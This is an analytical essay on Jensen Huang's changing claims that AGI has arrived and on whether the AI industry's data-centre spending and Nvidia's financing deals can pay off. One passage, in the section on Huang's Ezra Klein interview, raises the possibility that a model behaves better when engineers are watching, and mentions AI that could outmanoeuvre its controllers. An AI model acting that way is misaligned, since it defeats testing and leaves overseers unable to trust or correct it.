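Huang discussed AGI again on 15 September at the All-In Summit, a conference run by the hosts of a technology podcast. One of the hosts asked whether the AGI moment had come, and Huang said he thought so too, according to a Chinese transcript in 龙's *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠* (2026). The headline of another Chinese report, 新浪网's *黄仁勋回应AI减速论* (2026), has him saying that AI was close to AGI. The transcript is better evidence because it includes the question, but both are translations from English.

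He then said that some AI was already superintelligent within a narrow field. He needed a self-driving car only to drive, not to make him an omelette, and he said it already had a tenth of the accident rate of human drivers. He also described AI that designs proteins and screens possible drugs as superintelligent in its field.

That is much narrower than the usual meaning of "superintelligence". By Huang's definition, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 was superintelligent. Specialised systems may well be the most useful kind, but his use of the word has no bearing on the systems that worry people such as Dario Amodei, who three days earlier had called for slower progress at the frontier to allow more time for safety research.

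Huang was there partly to answer Amodei. He agreed that people should take safety very seriously, but he called estimates of the chance of human extinction made up and irresponsible. He listed forecasts that he said had failed: that AI would replace radiologists within five years, that it would write 90% of code within six to twelve months, and that half of entry-level jobs would disappear. He said people should keep a record of such predictions and somebody should be held accountable for them.

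Huang is a bit harsh on other people's forecasts. AI may not have written 90% of code by the predicted date, but it now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so that forecast was wrong more about timing than direction. Radiology is a better example of a failed forecast. Neither example tells us much about extinction, because a person can be wrong about jobs and right about danger. Huang's own five-year forecast, which began with the words "I'm guessing", is no more scientific than an estimate from Amodei.

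Huang's declarations could also cause confusion, which matters more than who has the better record. If he says that AGI has arrived and the world is obviously fine, listeners may conclude that the many people who warned about AGI's dangers were wrong. Those warnings were mainly about AI that can act for itself across most fields and outmanoeuvre the people trying to control it. An agent that might make a hit app, or a car that drives safely, is no evidence about that more capable kind of AI.

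In an interview with the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, published on 23 September, Huang argued that safety is an engineering problem. 董, in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火*, reports that he sees AI as software without a will of its own, which developers can make safe by isolating and testing it. Huang said that Nvidia spends 80% of its research effort on checking its designs, and that AI labs should move towards that share. He also said that a lab that had lost control of its technology should stop releasing products until it regained control. This is sound advice, and stricter than what the labs do. But testing may be less reliable for AI models than for chips, because a model might behave better when engineers are watching.

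### Whether the statements are consistent

With the definitions filled in, Huang's statements look like this:

| Date | What he said about AGI | What he meant by it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 and March 2024 | About five years away | AI that does well on tests made for people | Nearly true for written exams; other tests are open until 2028 or 2029 |
| March 2024 | No date | AI that works like a human mind | Scientists still don't agree on how to tell |
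| 23 March 2026 | Achieved | AI that could build a company worth $1 billion, even briefly | Possible, but he gave no example of one |
| 26 August 2026 | Achieved "for many tasks" | AI that matches people at some tasks | True, and true of much older software |
| 6 September 2026 | "Has arrived" | He didn't say | Nobody can check it |
| 15 September 2026 | The moment has come | He didn't say, but he described superintelligence in single fields | True of superintelligence in that narrow sense |

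Someone could believe all of Huang's claims at once: that AI will pass every exam by 2029, that an agent might, with luck, create a successful app today, and that nobody can predict when a machine will have a human mind. In that sense, his defenders are right that he has been consistent.

Huang's declarations in 2026 did not use the tests behind his forecast of AGI for 2029. He first took up Fridman's definition, then one that covered only some tasks, and then posted without any definition. The first two were easier to satisfy than they sounded. To claim that AGI had arrived three years ahead of his forecast, he would have had to show that AI now did well on all the tests he had originally listed. He might have made a decent case for the written ones.

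Huang's attitude to the term also changed with the occasion. On the August earnings call he described AGI as a senseless milestone, but in a September post on X he treated it as a reason for congratulations. The two statements are consistent if he regards the term as a bit of fun, but most people who read the post hadn't listened to the call.

### Salesmanship

TechSpot wrote that Huang sounded in both March and September as if he was "just trying to sell more Nvidia chips". That is hard to deny in the case of the September post. He gave the number of chips behind the model before the news about AGI, and ended with the number of chips still to come. The company he congratulated is a large Nvidia customer, and Nvidia owns part of it.

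Huang also told Fridman that in his keynotes he is "shaping the belief system of my partners in the industry". Nvidia's chips go into other companies' computers and data centres, so those companies have to prepare for a product long before it is ready. "I can't do what I do without having convinced them first," he said. He was talking about product plans, not AGI, but a belief that AGI has arrived would encourage the same companies to build more.

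Huang's defenders can point to remarks that a pure salesman might have left out. At Stanford in 2024, someone asked him how many more chip factories the world would need. He said it would need more, but warned against assuming that demand would grow as fast as people thought, because each chip would do more work. He refused to give a date for the most ambitious kind of AGI, though a near one would have made better headlines. When Reitzes all but asked him to promise a surge in orders from AGI, Huang predicted more demand but dismissed the milestone itself.

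These examples are weaker than they look. When Huang talked about factories, he was also advertising how fast his chips improve, by "a million times over 10 years". By September 2026 he was telling Klein that the computing power people need might grow a billionfold. When he gave agents zero odds of building Nvidia, he was in effect telling investors that no customer can use AI to copy the company. Even calling AGI senseless helps a chip maker. If orders depended on AGI, a delay at OpenAI would be bad for Nvidia, but customers who can profit from tokens have a reason to buy chips whether or not AGI ever comes.

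Nearly everything Huang says about AGI is therefore good for Nvidia in some way, including the statements that contradict the hype. His motive can't help anyone decide which statements to believe, but the terms he attaches to them are more useful. In 2023 and 2024 he gave a definition and a deadline, and outsiders can hold him to both. In March 2026 he went along with somebody else's definition, but he explained its loophole within seconds. In August he added the words "for many tasks", which limited his claim, though vaguely.

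Huang did not define AGI in his post of 6 September, although he had spent years saying a definition was necessary. The post was his plainest announcement of AGI, and no interviewer was there to ask what he meant, so it can't be defended on the grounds that he always states his terms. Even in a short post, he could have written "Astra does well on nearly every exam we can give it", which is only a few words longer than "AGI has arrived" and would have been close to true.

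Nadella's complaint about companies "self-claiming" AGI doesn't quite cover this case, since Huang was praising another company's model, but Huang was hardly an independent judge. In March 2024 he had asked for an agreed set of tests and a passing score for deciding when AGI had been reached. When he announced two and a half years later that it had been, there were still no agreed tests, and he had stopped asking for them.

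## How doubt about AGI coexists with record spending on AI

On the August 2026 call in which Huang dismissed AGI milestones as senseless, Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow by about 70% in its next financial year. Nadella spent much of 2025 questioning the labs' announcements while Microsoft built what was then the most powerful AI data centre in the world. Perhaps neither man meant what he said about AGI, or the spending may never have depended on it. For Microsoft, the evidence mostly supports the second explanation. Nvidia is harder to judge, because it now invests in its customers and backs some of their building projects.

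### The size of the spending

Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2026. Alphabet plans to spend up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Together, the four plan to spend up to $740 billion, about 80% more than the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware reports they spent in 2025. SpaceX, which owns xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion more.

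By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The count includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. For 2027 alone, Nvidia expects the five largest hyperscalers to spend $1.3 trillion, while several banks expect about $1 trillion.

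A chart in Michael Parekh's newsletter (2026) puts the AI build-out at 3.6% of American GDP, compared with 2.2% for the railways at their peak and 1.1% for the internet and telecoms boom. These comparisons are rough because companies like Amazon also build warehouses and put some of their data centres abroad.

Until recently, the big technology companies could pay for their AI spending out of profits. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX each spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in, though Microsoft did not. About a third of the industry's AI investment now comes from debt, according to *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026). Companies that borrow have to make payments on time, so they can't wait years for a return as easily as companies that spend their own profits.

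### Microsoft's pause

In 2023 Microsoft moved faster than its competitors to lease sites, start construction and secure electricity. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expected it to overtake Amazon in 2026 or 2027. Then Microsoft gave up several sites it had planned to lease, and competitors including Google, Meta and Oracle took them. The slowdown made news in early 2025, though Patel dates it to the second half of 2024. His forecast for Microsoft's capacity in 2028 fell from 12 or 13 gigawatts to about 9.5. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and at Nvidia's 2026 prices the 3.5 gigawatts cut from the higher forecast would have cost about $210 billion.

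Nadella explained the pause in his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. Much of the capacity would have served OpenAI, and Nadella didn't want Microsoft to be "a hoster for one company". He expected that any AI company that grew large enough would eventually build its own data centres. He preferred to serve many smaller customers, who also buy databases and storage, where he expected to make much of the profit.

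He also didn't want to "get stuck with massive scale of one generation" of chips. Nvidia had begun to release new generations faster, and each needs different power and cooling, so a building designed for one may not suit the next. If one company builds four gigawatts of capacity this year and another builds one gigawatt a year for four years, both end up with four gigawatts. By then, all of the first company's chips are four years old, while most of the second company's are newer and do more work for the same electricity. But the second company has less capacity to sell in the meantime, as Microsoft did when it waited.

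The pause may have set Microsoft back considerably. Dylan Patel expected Oracle, a fifth of Microsoft's size in this business, to pass it by the end of 2027. In the weeks before the interview, Microsoft had also signed deals to rent capacity from Iris Energy, Nebius and Lambda, three neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips). When Patel asked how this fitted with the pause, Nadella answered that renting was fine once Microsoft could see the demand. Microsoft does seem to have underestimated demand, but renting has the advantage that the neocloud owns the chips when they go out of date.

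The pause is good evidence that Nadella's doubts were sincere. A chief executive who expected AGI within three years would hardly have let 3.5 gigawatts of capacity go to competitors. He gave up business by pausing, which makes the pause stronger evidence than a remark on a podcast.

### Fairwater and the superintelligence team

Nadella gave that interview at Fairwater 2, a new Microsoft data centre in Atlanta. Microsoft was building several Fairwaters, each with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, with a total capacity of more than two gigawatts. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said the new site had about ten times the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-5. Fast connections would link it to a neighbouring site and to others in Wisconsin, so that they could all train a single model together.

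Linked data centres are an odd thing for a sceptic to build. Answering office workers' questions doesn't require them, so Microsoft was betting that much larger models would be worth training. Nadella said the same buildings would later run finished models and generate training data, but separate buildings close to where ordinary customers live would serve them just as well. Microsoft paid extra to be able to train a giant model, which makes sense only if someone may want to train one.

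Microsoft made a similar but smaller bet when it set up a superintelligence team, after the October 2025 agreement left it free to pursue AGI. Mustafa Suleyman leads the team, and Nadella said its hires included a researcher who had worked on Google's Gemini 2.5. Microsoft trained the team's first text model, a modest one, on about 15,000 chips. The model entered the Chatbot Arena rankings in about 13th place but had fallen to 36th by the time of the interview.

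Nadella said that copying OpenAI's work would waste computing power, since Microsoft could already use OpenAI's models. He wanted Microsoft's own AI team to make cheaper models for the company's products and do research to prepare for later breakthroughs. On this account, the team is partly insurance for 2032, when Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models run out, and the company could want that insurance even if it considered such breakthroughs unlikely.

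Dwarkesh Patel then asked what a company in Nadella's position should build if Nadella expected AGI around 2040, Altman expected it in three years, and the equipment wore out in five. Nadella said he would treat computing power for research like any other research budget and increase it perhaps tenfold every couple of years. All other spending had to follow demand. A company could build ahead of its customers, he said, but it needed a plan for demand that didn't go "completely off kilter".

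This answer is coherent, and most of the spending it describes doesn't require AGI. But Nadella didn't say what share goes to research. If it is 10% of Microsoft's $170 billion, the company is mainly serving customers, but if it is 50%, Microsoft is betting heavily on something its chief executive was reluctant to predict.

### What a gigawatt has to earn

Whether ordinary demand can repay the spending depends on how much a data centre has to earn. Nvidia estimates that one gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $60 billion, including about $40 billion for Nvidia's own equipment. The rest pays for land, buildings, power, cooling and other suppliers' equipment.

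Suppose a company borrows the whole amount at 10% interest, and repays the Nvidia equipment over 5 years and everything else over 15. The yearly payment on a loan of P dollars at interest rate r over n years is

P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

This gives $10.6 billion a year for the equipment and $2.6 billion for the rest, or about $13.2 billion in total. Electricity for a gigawatt running all year adds only about $0.6 billion at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

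The result changes more with the working life of the chips than with the interest rate:

| Interest rate | Life of the equipment | Yearly cost of one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | $13.2 billion |
| 10% | 3 years | $18.7 billion |
| 10% | 8 years | $10.1 billion |
| 5% | 5 years | $11.2 billion |
| 15% | 5 years | $15.4 billion |

A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, so covering the $13.2 billion for one gigawatt takes about 55 million subscribers, or 1.3 million employees whose companies each pay $10,000 a year for their AI agents. Neither source of revenue requires AGI. Many companies would pay $10,000 for an agent that made a $100,000 programmer a fifth more productive.

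The industry plans more computing capacity than the current revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI could pay for. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate, according to its securities filing. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November. At $13.2 billion a year per gigawatt, their combined $118 billion would pay for about nine gigawatts, with nothing left for electricity, staff or research. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments alone come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment, which would cost $158 billion a year, more than three times its present revenue.

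This comparison is somewhat unfair to the industry. OpenAI's commitments run to 2030, and some of the equipment is older and cheaper. Google, Microsoft and Meta also use AI in their own products, and the $118 billion excludes that income. But adding what Microsoft earns from OpenAI would be a mistake, because OpenAI pays Microsoft out of money it has already collected from customers or investors.

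Huang gave a much rosier figure at the end of the August call, saying he had heard that data centres costing $50 billion now earned back their capital in less than a year. Nvidia's neocloud partners expect to have about eight gigawatts by the end of 2026. If Huang's figure were generally true, that capacity would earn over $400 billion a year, more than three times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A well-placed data centre may have done as well as Huang says, but the average one can't have.

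Current revenue doesn't justify the companies' spending plans, so they are relying on growth. That growth could come from useful AI that falls well short of AGI, but it has to come soon enough to pay for chips that last about five years.

### Krishna's argument that the spending cannot pay

Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, shares Nadella's doubts about AGI but sees them as a reason against the spending. In December 2025 he told Decoder, a podcast from The Verge, that filling a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $80 billion. At that price, the roughly 100 gigawatts that companies around the world had announced would cost $8 trillion. He said the companies would need about $800 billion of profit a year just to pay the interest, and he saw "no way" that they would get a return. He gave today's technology at most a 1% chance of reaching AGI.

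Krishna's estimate is, if anything, too low. His $800 billion covers 10% annual interest on $8 trillion but not repayment of the loan. Even at Nvidia's lower price of $60 billion per gigawatt, 100 gigawatts would cost about $1.3 trillion a year under the repayment terms above, eleven times the current combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

But earning that much might not require AGI. Dwarkesh Patel estimated that all human wages total around $60 trillion a year, and $1.3 trillion is about 2% of that. An AI that earned this much would be one of the most successful products in history, and people would still do nearly all work. Krishna expected AI to bring businesses trillions of dollars in productivity. So his pessimism about AGI doesn't by itself justify his pessimism about the spending. He would also have to believe that useful AI can't grow elevenfold in time.

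Some recent evidence contradicts that belief. Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, and even after growth slowed, it rose 47% from one quarter to the next. OpenAI's revenue, however, hardly changed in the two months to the end of November.

The research firm Gartner made a newer and more detailed version of Krishna's case in October 2026. Mills reports that Gartner expects AI providers to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and to take in no more than $3.6 trillion in related revenue. According to Ma (2026), in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?*, data centre owners would need $8.5 trillion by 2030 to cover their investment and financing costs and earn a 12% return.

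The gap between spending and revenue is hard to dismiss, but it is this large partly because Gartner's forecast ends in 2030. The forecast counts the full price of a chip bought in 2029, but most of the revenue from that chip will come after 2030. In a fast-growing industry, much of the equipment is always new, so spending exceeds revenue even if every purchase eventually pays for itself. The forecast is therefore better evidence that the industry will need outside money until 2030 than that the money will be lost.

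Krishna also assumed that companies would build everything they had announced. Microsoft's pause shows that they can change their plans, and lenders can also persuade them to. If the industry builds 40 gigawatts instead of 100, the yearly cost falls to about $530 billion, which is still over four times the two labs' revenue but much easier to cover.

### The cost of building too little

Some executives argue that building too little is the greater danger. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in 2024 that underinvesting was far riskier than overinvesting, because Alphabet could find other uses for spare capacity. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2025 that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but thought it would be worse to be unprepared if superintelligence came early.

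This argument can justify building even for someone who thinks AGI unlikely. Say that a company will lose $20 billion on an extra gigawatt if demand is modest, and will miss $60 billion of business by not having it if demand is huge. If p is the probability of huge demand, building is the better choice when

p × 60 > (1 − p) × 20

which means when p is above 25%. A chief executive who puts it at 30% should build, although he thinks the data centre will probably lose money.

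The decision to build depends on the $60 billion loss from not building, which nobody can observe in advance. An executive who wants to build can always imagine a larger loss, and the possibility of superintelligence makes that imagined loss almost unlimited. The $20 billion loss from overbuilding is also uncertain. If every competitor builds for the same reason and demand turns out to be modest, they will all have capacity to rent out at once. Prices will collapse, and each company will lose far more than it expected.

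Nadella clearly doesn't fully accept this reasoning, since he let Oracle take business he could have had. He had also predicted a surplus of computing power in 2027 and 2028. In August, however, Nvidia expected a shortage of chips until at least January 2028. Nvidia has reason to talk about shortages because it sells chips, but it probably believed this forecast, since it had also told its suppliers to prepare for that level of demand, and doing so just to mislead investors would be expensive.

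### Whether the equipment can be reused

Spending on AI would be less risky if the owners could use their data centres for other things. Nadella wanted Azure to have a "fungible" fleet, one that can switch between tasks and between different companies' models. He said building for a single model design was scary because one new technique could make the whole network useless. Huang uses the same word to sell Nvidia's chips, which run nearly all the leading models at every stage from training to daily use.

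This flexibility protects an owner if one customer fails. If a lab goes bankrupt, the owner can rent the same chips to a competitor, and if everyone moves from one lab's models to another's, the new models need chips too. It helps much less if demand for AI falls everywhere. The owner could then rent out the chips for scientific simulations or film effects, but those markets are far too small to use tens of gigawatts of chips.

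Chips also lose value when better ones come out. Nvidia described its products as durable and, on the same call, announced that its new Vera Rubin system produces tokens at a thirty-fifth of the cost of the previous generation's best system. Customers will still rent older chips while new ones are scarce, but once the shortage ends, owners may have to rent them out for less than they cost to run.

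Nvidia's durability claim therefore depends on the shortage lasting. It may last, and a chip that already runs at full capacity can keep earning for years. But if an owner counts on eight years of earnings and gets three, a gigawatt will cost $18.7 billion a year instead of $10.1 billion.

The land, the building and the power connection keep their value better than the chips, since the owner can reuse them for several generations of hardware. But by Nvidia's figures, they make up at most a third of the cost. Nadella's slower pace makes more sense as protection than hoping to find another use for old chips.

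### How Nvidia profits and what it risks

Nvidia is in an easier position than its customers because it gets paid when it delivers the chips. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and a profit of $65.3 billion. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of the revenue. Nvidia's sales per gigawatt of data-centre capacity have also grown, from about $18 billion with Hopper chips to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin.

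Huang seems able to be so relaxed about the definition of AGI because customers buy the chips whether or not they expect AGI. Events in November showed that Nvidia's sales don't depend on what Huang says, either. He resigned on 12 November over a scandal in his private life, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over temporarily. Five days later she raised the growth forecast for the next financial year from 70% to 75%, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November.

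Nvidia depends on its customers being able to pay, and several of the largest can't do so from their own income. Kress said in August that the frontier labs were growing faster than their finances could support. Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in them. It had also arranged for six investment firms, including Apollo and BlackRock, to set up platforms that would raise more than $500 billion from other investors for the labs' data centres.

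Critics call it circular financing when Nvidia invests in a lab that buys its chips. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion and the lab spends it all on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports $10 billion of sales, although the money was its own. The chips cost only about $2.5 billion to make, because Nvidia's gross margin is roughly 75%. If its shares in the lab become worthless, Nvidia has lost about $2.5 billion in cash. That isn't much for Nvidia, but its own shareholders may have paid a high price for their shares because of sales that Nvidia funded itself.

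Nvidia expected the criticism, and Kress answered it on the call. She said that the labs' technology and customers are real and that Nvidia expects the labs to become the largest technology companies in history. She added that the investments were a small part of Nvidia's spare cash and that other customers can use the chips if a lab fails. The figures partly support this. The nearly $50 billion of Nvidia's own money is less than half of one quarter's data centre sales, so it can account for only a small share of revenue. However, Nvidia expects labs that need its financial backing to provide about a quarter of its business next year.

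### The Ohio guarantee

Guarantees can expose Nvidia to more risk than its investments do. In July 2026, it was in talks to guarantee $250 billion of debt for OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio, according to *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026). By August, it had cut the amount to less than half, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026).

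The final guarantee covers up to $105 billion of the data centres' value, not OpenAI's rent, as Dina (2026) explains in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*. Under a typical guarantee of this kind, if the lenders expected a building to be worth $10 billion but could get only $6 billion for it, the guarantor would pay them the other $4 billion.

In return, OpenAI promised that the campus would use only Nvidia equipment, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). The initial plan is for 4.25 gigawatts. At $40 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia would make about $170 billion in sales for each generation of chips the site installs, and it expects the site to go through several generations over 20 years.

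Nvidia's losses could all come at once. If companies no longer needed so many data centres, the buildings would lose value, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, its shares in the labs would fall, and lenders would ask it to pay on the guarantee. Huang's point about finding other customers offers little reassurance, because they would be cutting back too.

Nvidia's exposure is also limited. It had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October, and the most it could owe was $118 billion, including the $105 billion linked to OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The obligation grows only as construction proceeds. Even the full amount is less than Nvidia's profits from two recent quarters, though Nvidia would have to pay it after profits had fallen.

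Nvidia also promises neoclouds that it will pay for part of a data centre's capacity if nobody else rents it. This reassures lenders, and in return Nvidia takes a share of the rent above an agreed minimum. Kress said Nvidia gets "paid twice", for the equipment and again from the rent. If demand is weak, Nvidia will instead pay to rent back chips it has already sold.

These deals mean that Nvidia now needs the AI labs to grow into very large businesses, though it still doesn't need anyone to build AGI. Huang may find AGI milestones senseless, but Nvidia has staked tens of billions of dollars on companies trying to reach them. He told analysts that his only regret about investing in the labs was not doing it sooner and with more money.

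### What executives tell different audiences

Another possible explanation is that chief executives talk about AGI differently depending on who is listening. Investors want to hear about paying customers, so Microsoft presents its data centres as a response to demand. Leading researchers can work anywhere and often want to build something historic, so Microsoft recruits them to a superintelligence team rather than an office-software research group. Nadella seems to recognise that such incentives shape public claims, since he attributed the labs' revenue forecasts to their need for money.

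Nvidia's Kress told analysts that AI labs were "once-in-a-generation companies". Later that afternoon, Huang told the same analysts to ignore the labs' main goal, AGI, and look at profitable tokens. The two remarks don't contradict each other, and together they give investors a reason to buy Nvidia's shares whether or not they believe in AGI.

Executives' choosing their words for an audience can explain a change of tone, but not $740 billion of spending. The companies spend the same amount whoever is listening, so their spending is better evidence of what they expect than their interviews are. Microsoft's spending fits a company that thinks AI will be very useful but is unsure about AGI. It builds a lot, but avoids depending on a single customer or generation of chips, and it still pays for its data centres with its own cash.

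### Is it a bubble?

A bubble is a rise in prices or investment that depends mainly on people's belief that it will continue. Investors have warned of an AI bubble for years. Ma lists the occasions, including each time Nvidia's value passed another trillion dollars, the release of a cheap and capable model by the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025, and Altman's admission that year that AI was in a bubble. Each time, company earnings kept growing and share prices rose to new records.

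The warnings increased in October 2026, when lenders became nervous. Companies worldwide issued only $23 billion of AI-related debt in September, down from $113 billion in June, according to Financial Times figures cited by Mills. JPMorgan tightened its lending. The yield on the debt of CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds and partly owned by Nvidia, rose above 15%, meaning investors wanted more than 15% a year for the risk of holding it. CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% but recovered after Huang defended the company, telling Bloomberg that it needed no financial support.

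At the end of that month, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in value in a day, partly because of the spending figures. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, warned that trouble at a few technology companies could spread to the whole economy, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, replied to the October warnings by asking, "How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?" He thought investors had spent three years taking every bad sign to mean the boom was ending, and he saw no reason to take this one more seriously. He considered CoreWeave unusually risky, and chip makers' results showed demand remained strong. But he said the more speculative companies couldn't keep borrowing as interest rates rose.

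Repeated false alarms about a bubble are weak evidence that there isn't one, because every bubble produces them before it bursts. Strong chip orders are also weak evidence, since companies would place them in a bubble too. Sales to end customers are better evidence, and Mills points to Anthropic as the main counterexample to the pessimists. In the third quarter, the company took in more cash than it spent, although it still made an operating loss.

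Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, quotes a Wall Street veteran who considers the shortage of credit healthy because it could make the boom last longer. That is plausible if lenders refuse only the worst projects, but less so if they panic and refuse good ones too.

Slow adoption by customers may be a bigger threat than nervous lenders. Ioannis Antonoglou, a co-founder of Reflection AI, thinks businesses may need ten or twenty years to redesign their operations around AI, according to Mills. Nadella also expects the reorganisation to be slow. If they are right, companies will replace the chips they are buying now several times before most of the benefits arrive. Nadella's theory of how technology spreads is therefore one of the better arguments against the industry's spending, though it is weaker against a company that adds capacity gradually.

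People's views on AGI don't determine whether they think AI is in a bubble. Altman believed both that AGI was close and that there was a bubble. Krishna doubts AGI and thinks the spending can't pay off, while Nadella shared some of that doubt in 2025 but kept building. All of these positions make sense, because investors can overpay for a technology that works. Many internet companies went bankrupt after 2000, but the internet still changed the economy. A crash in AI shares would show that companies had built too much too soon, but little about what the models can do or how dangerous they are.
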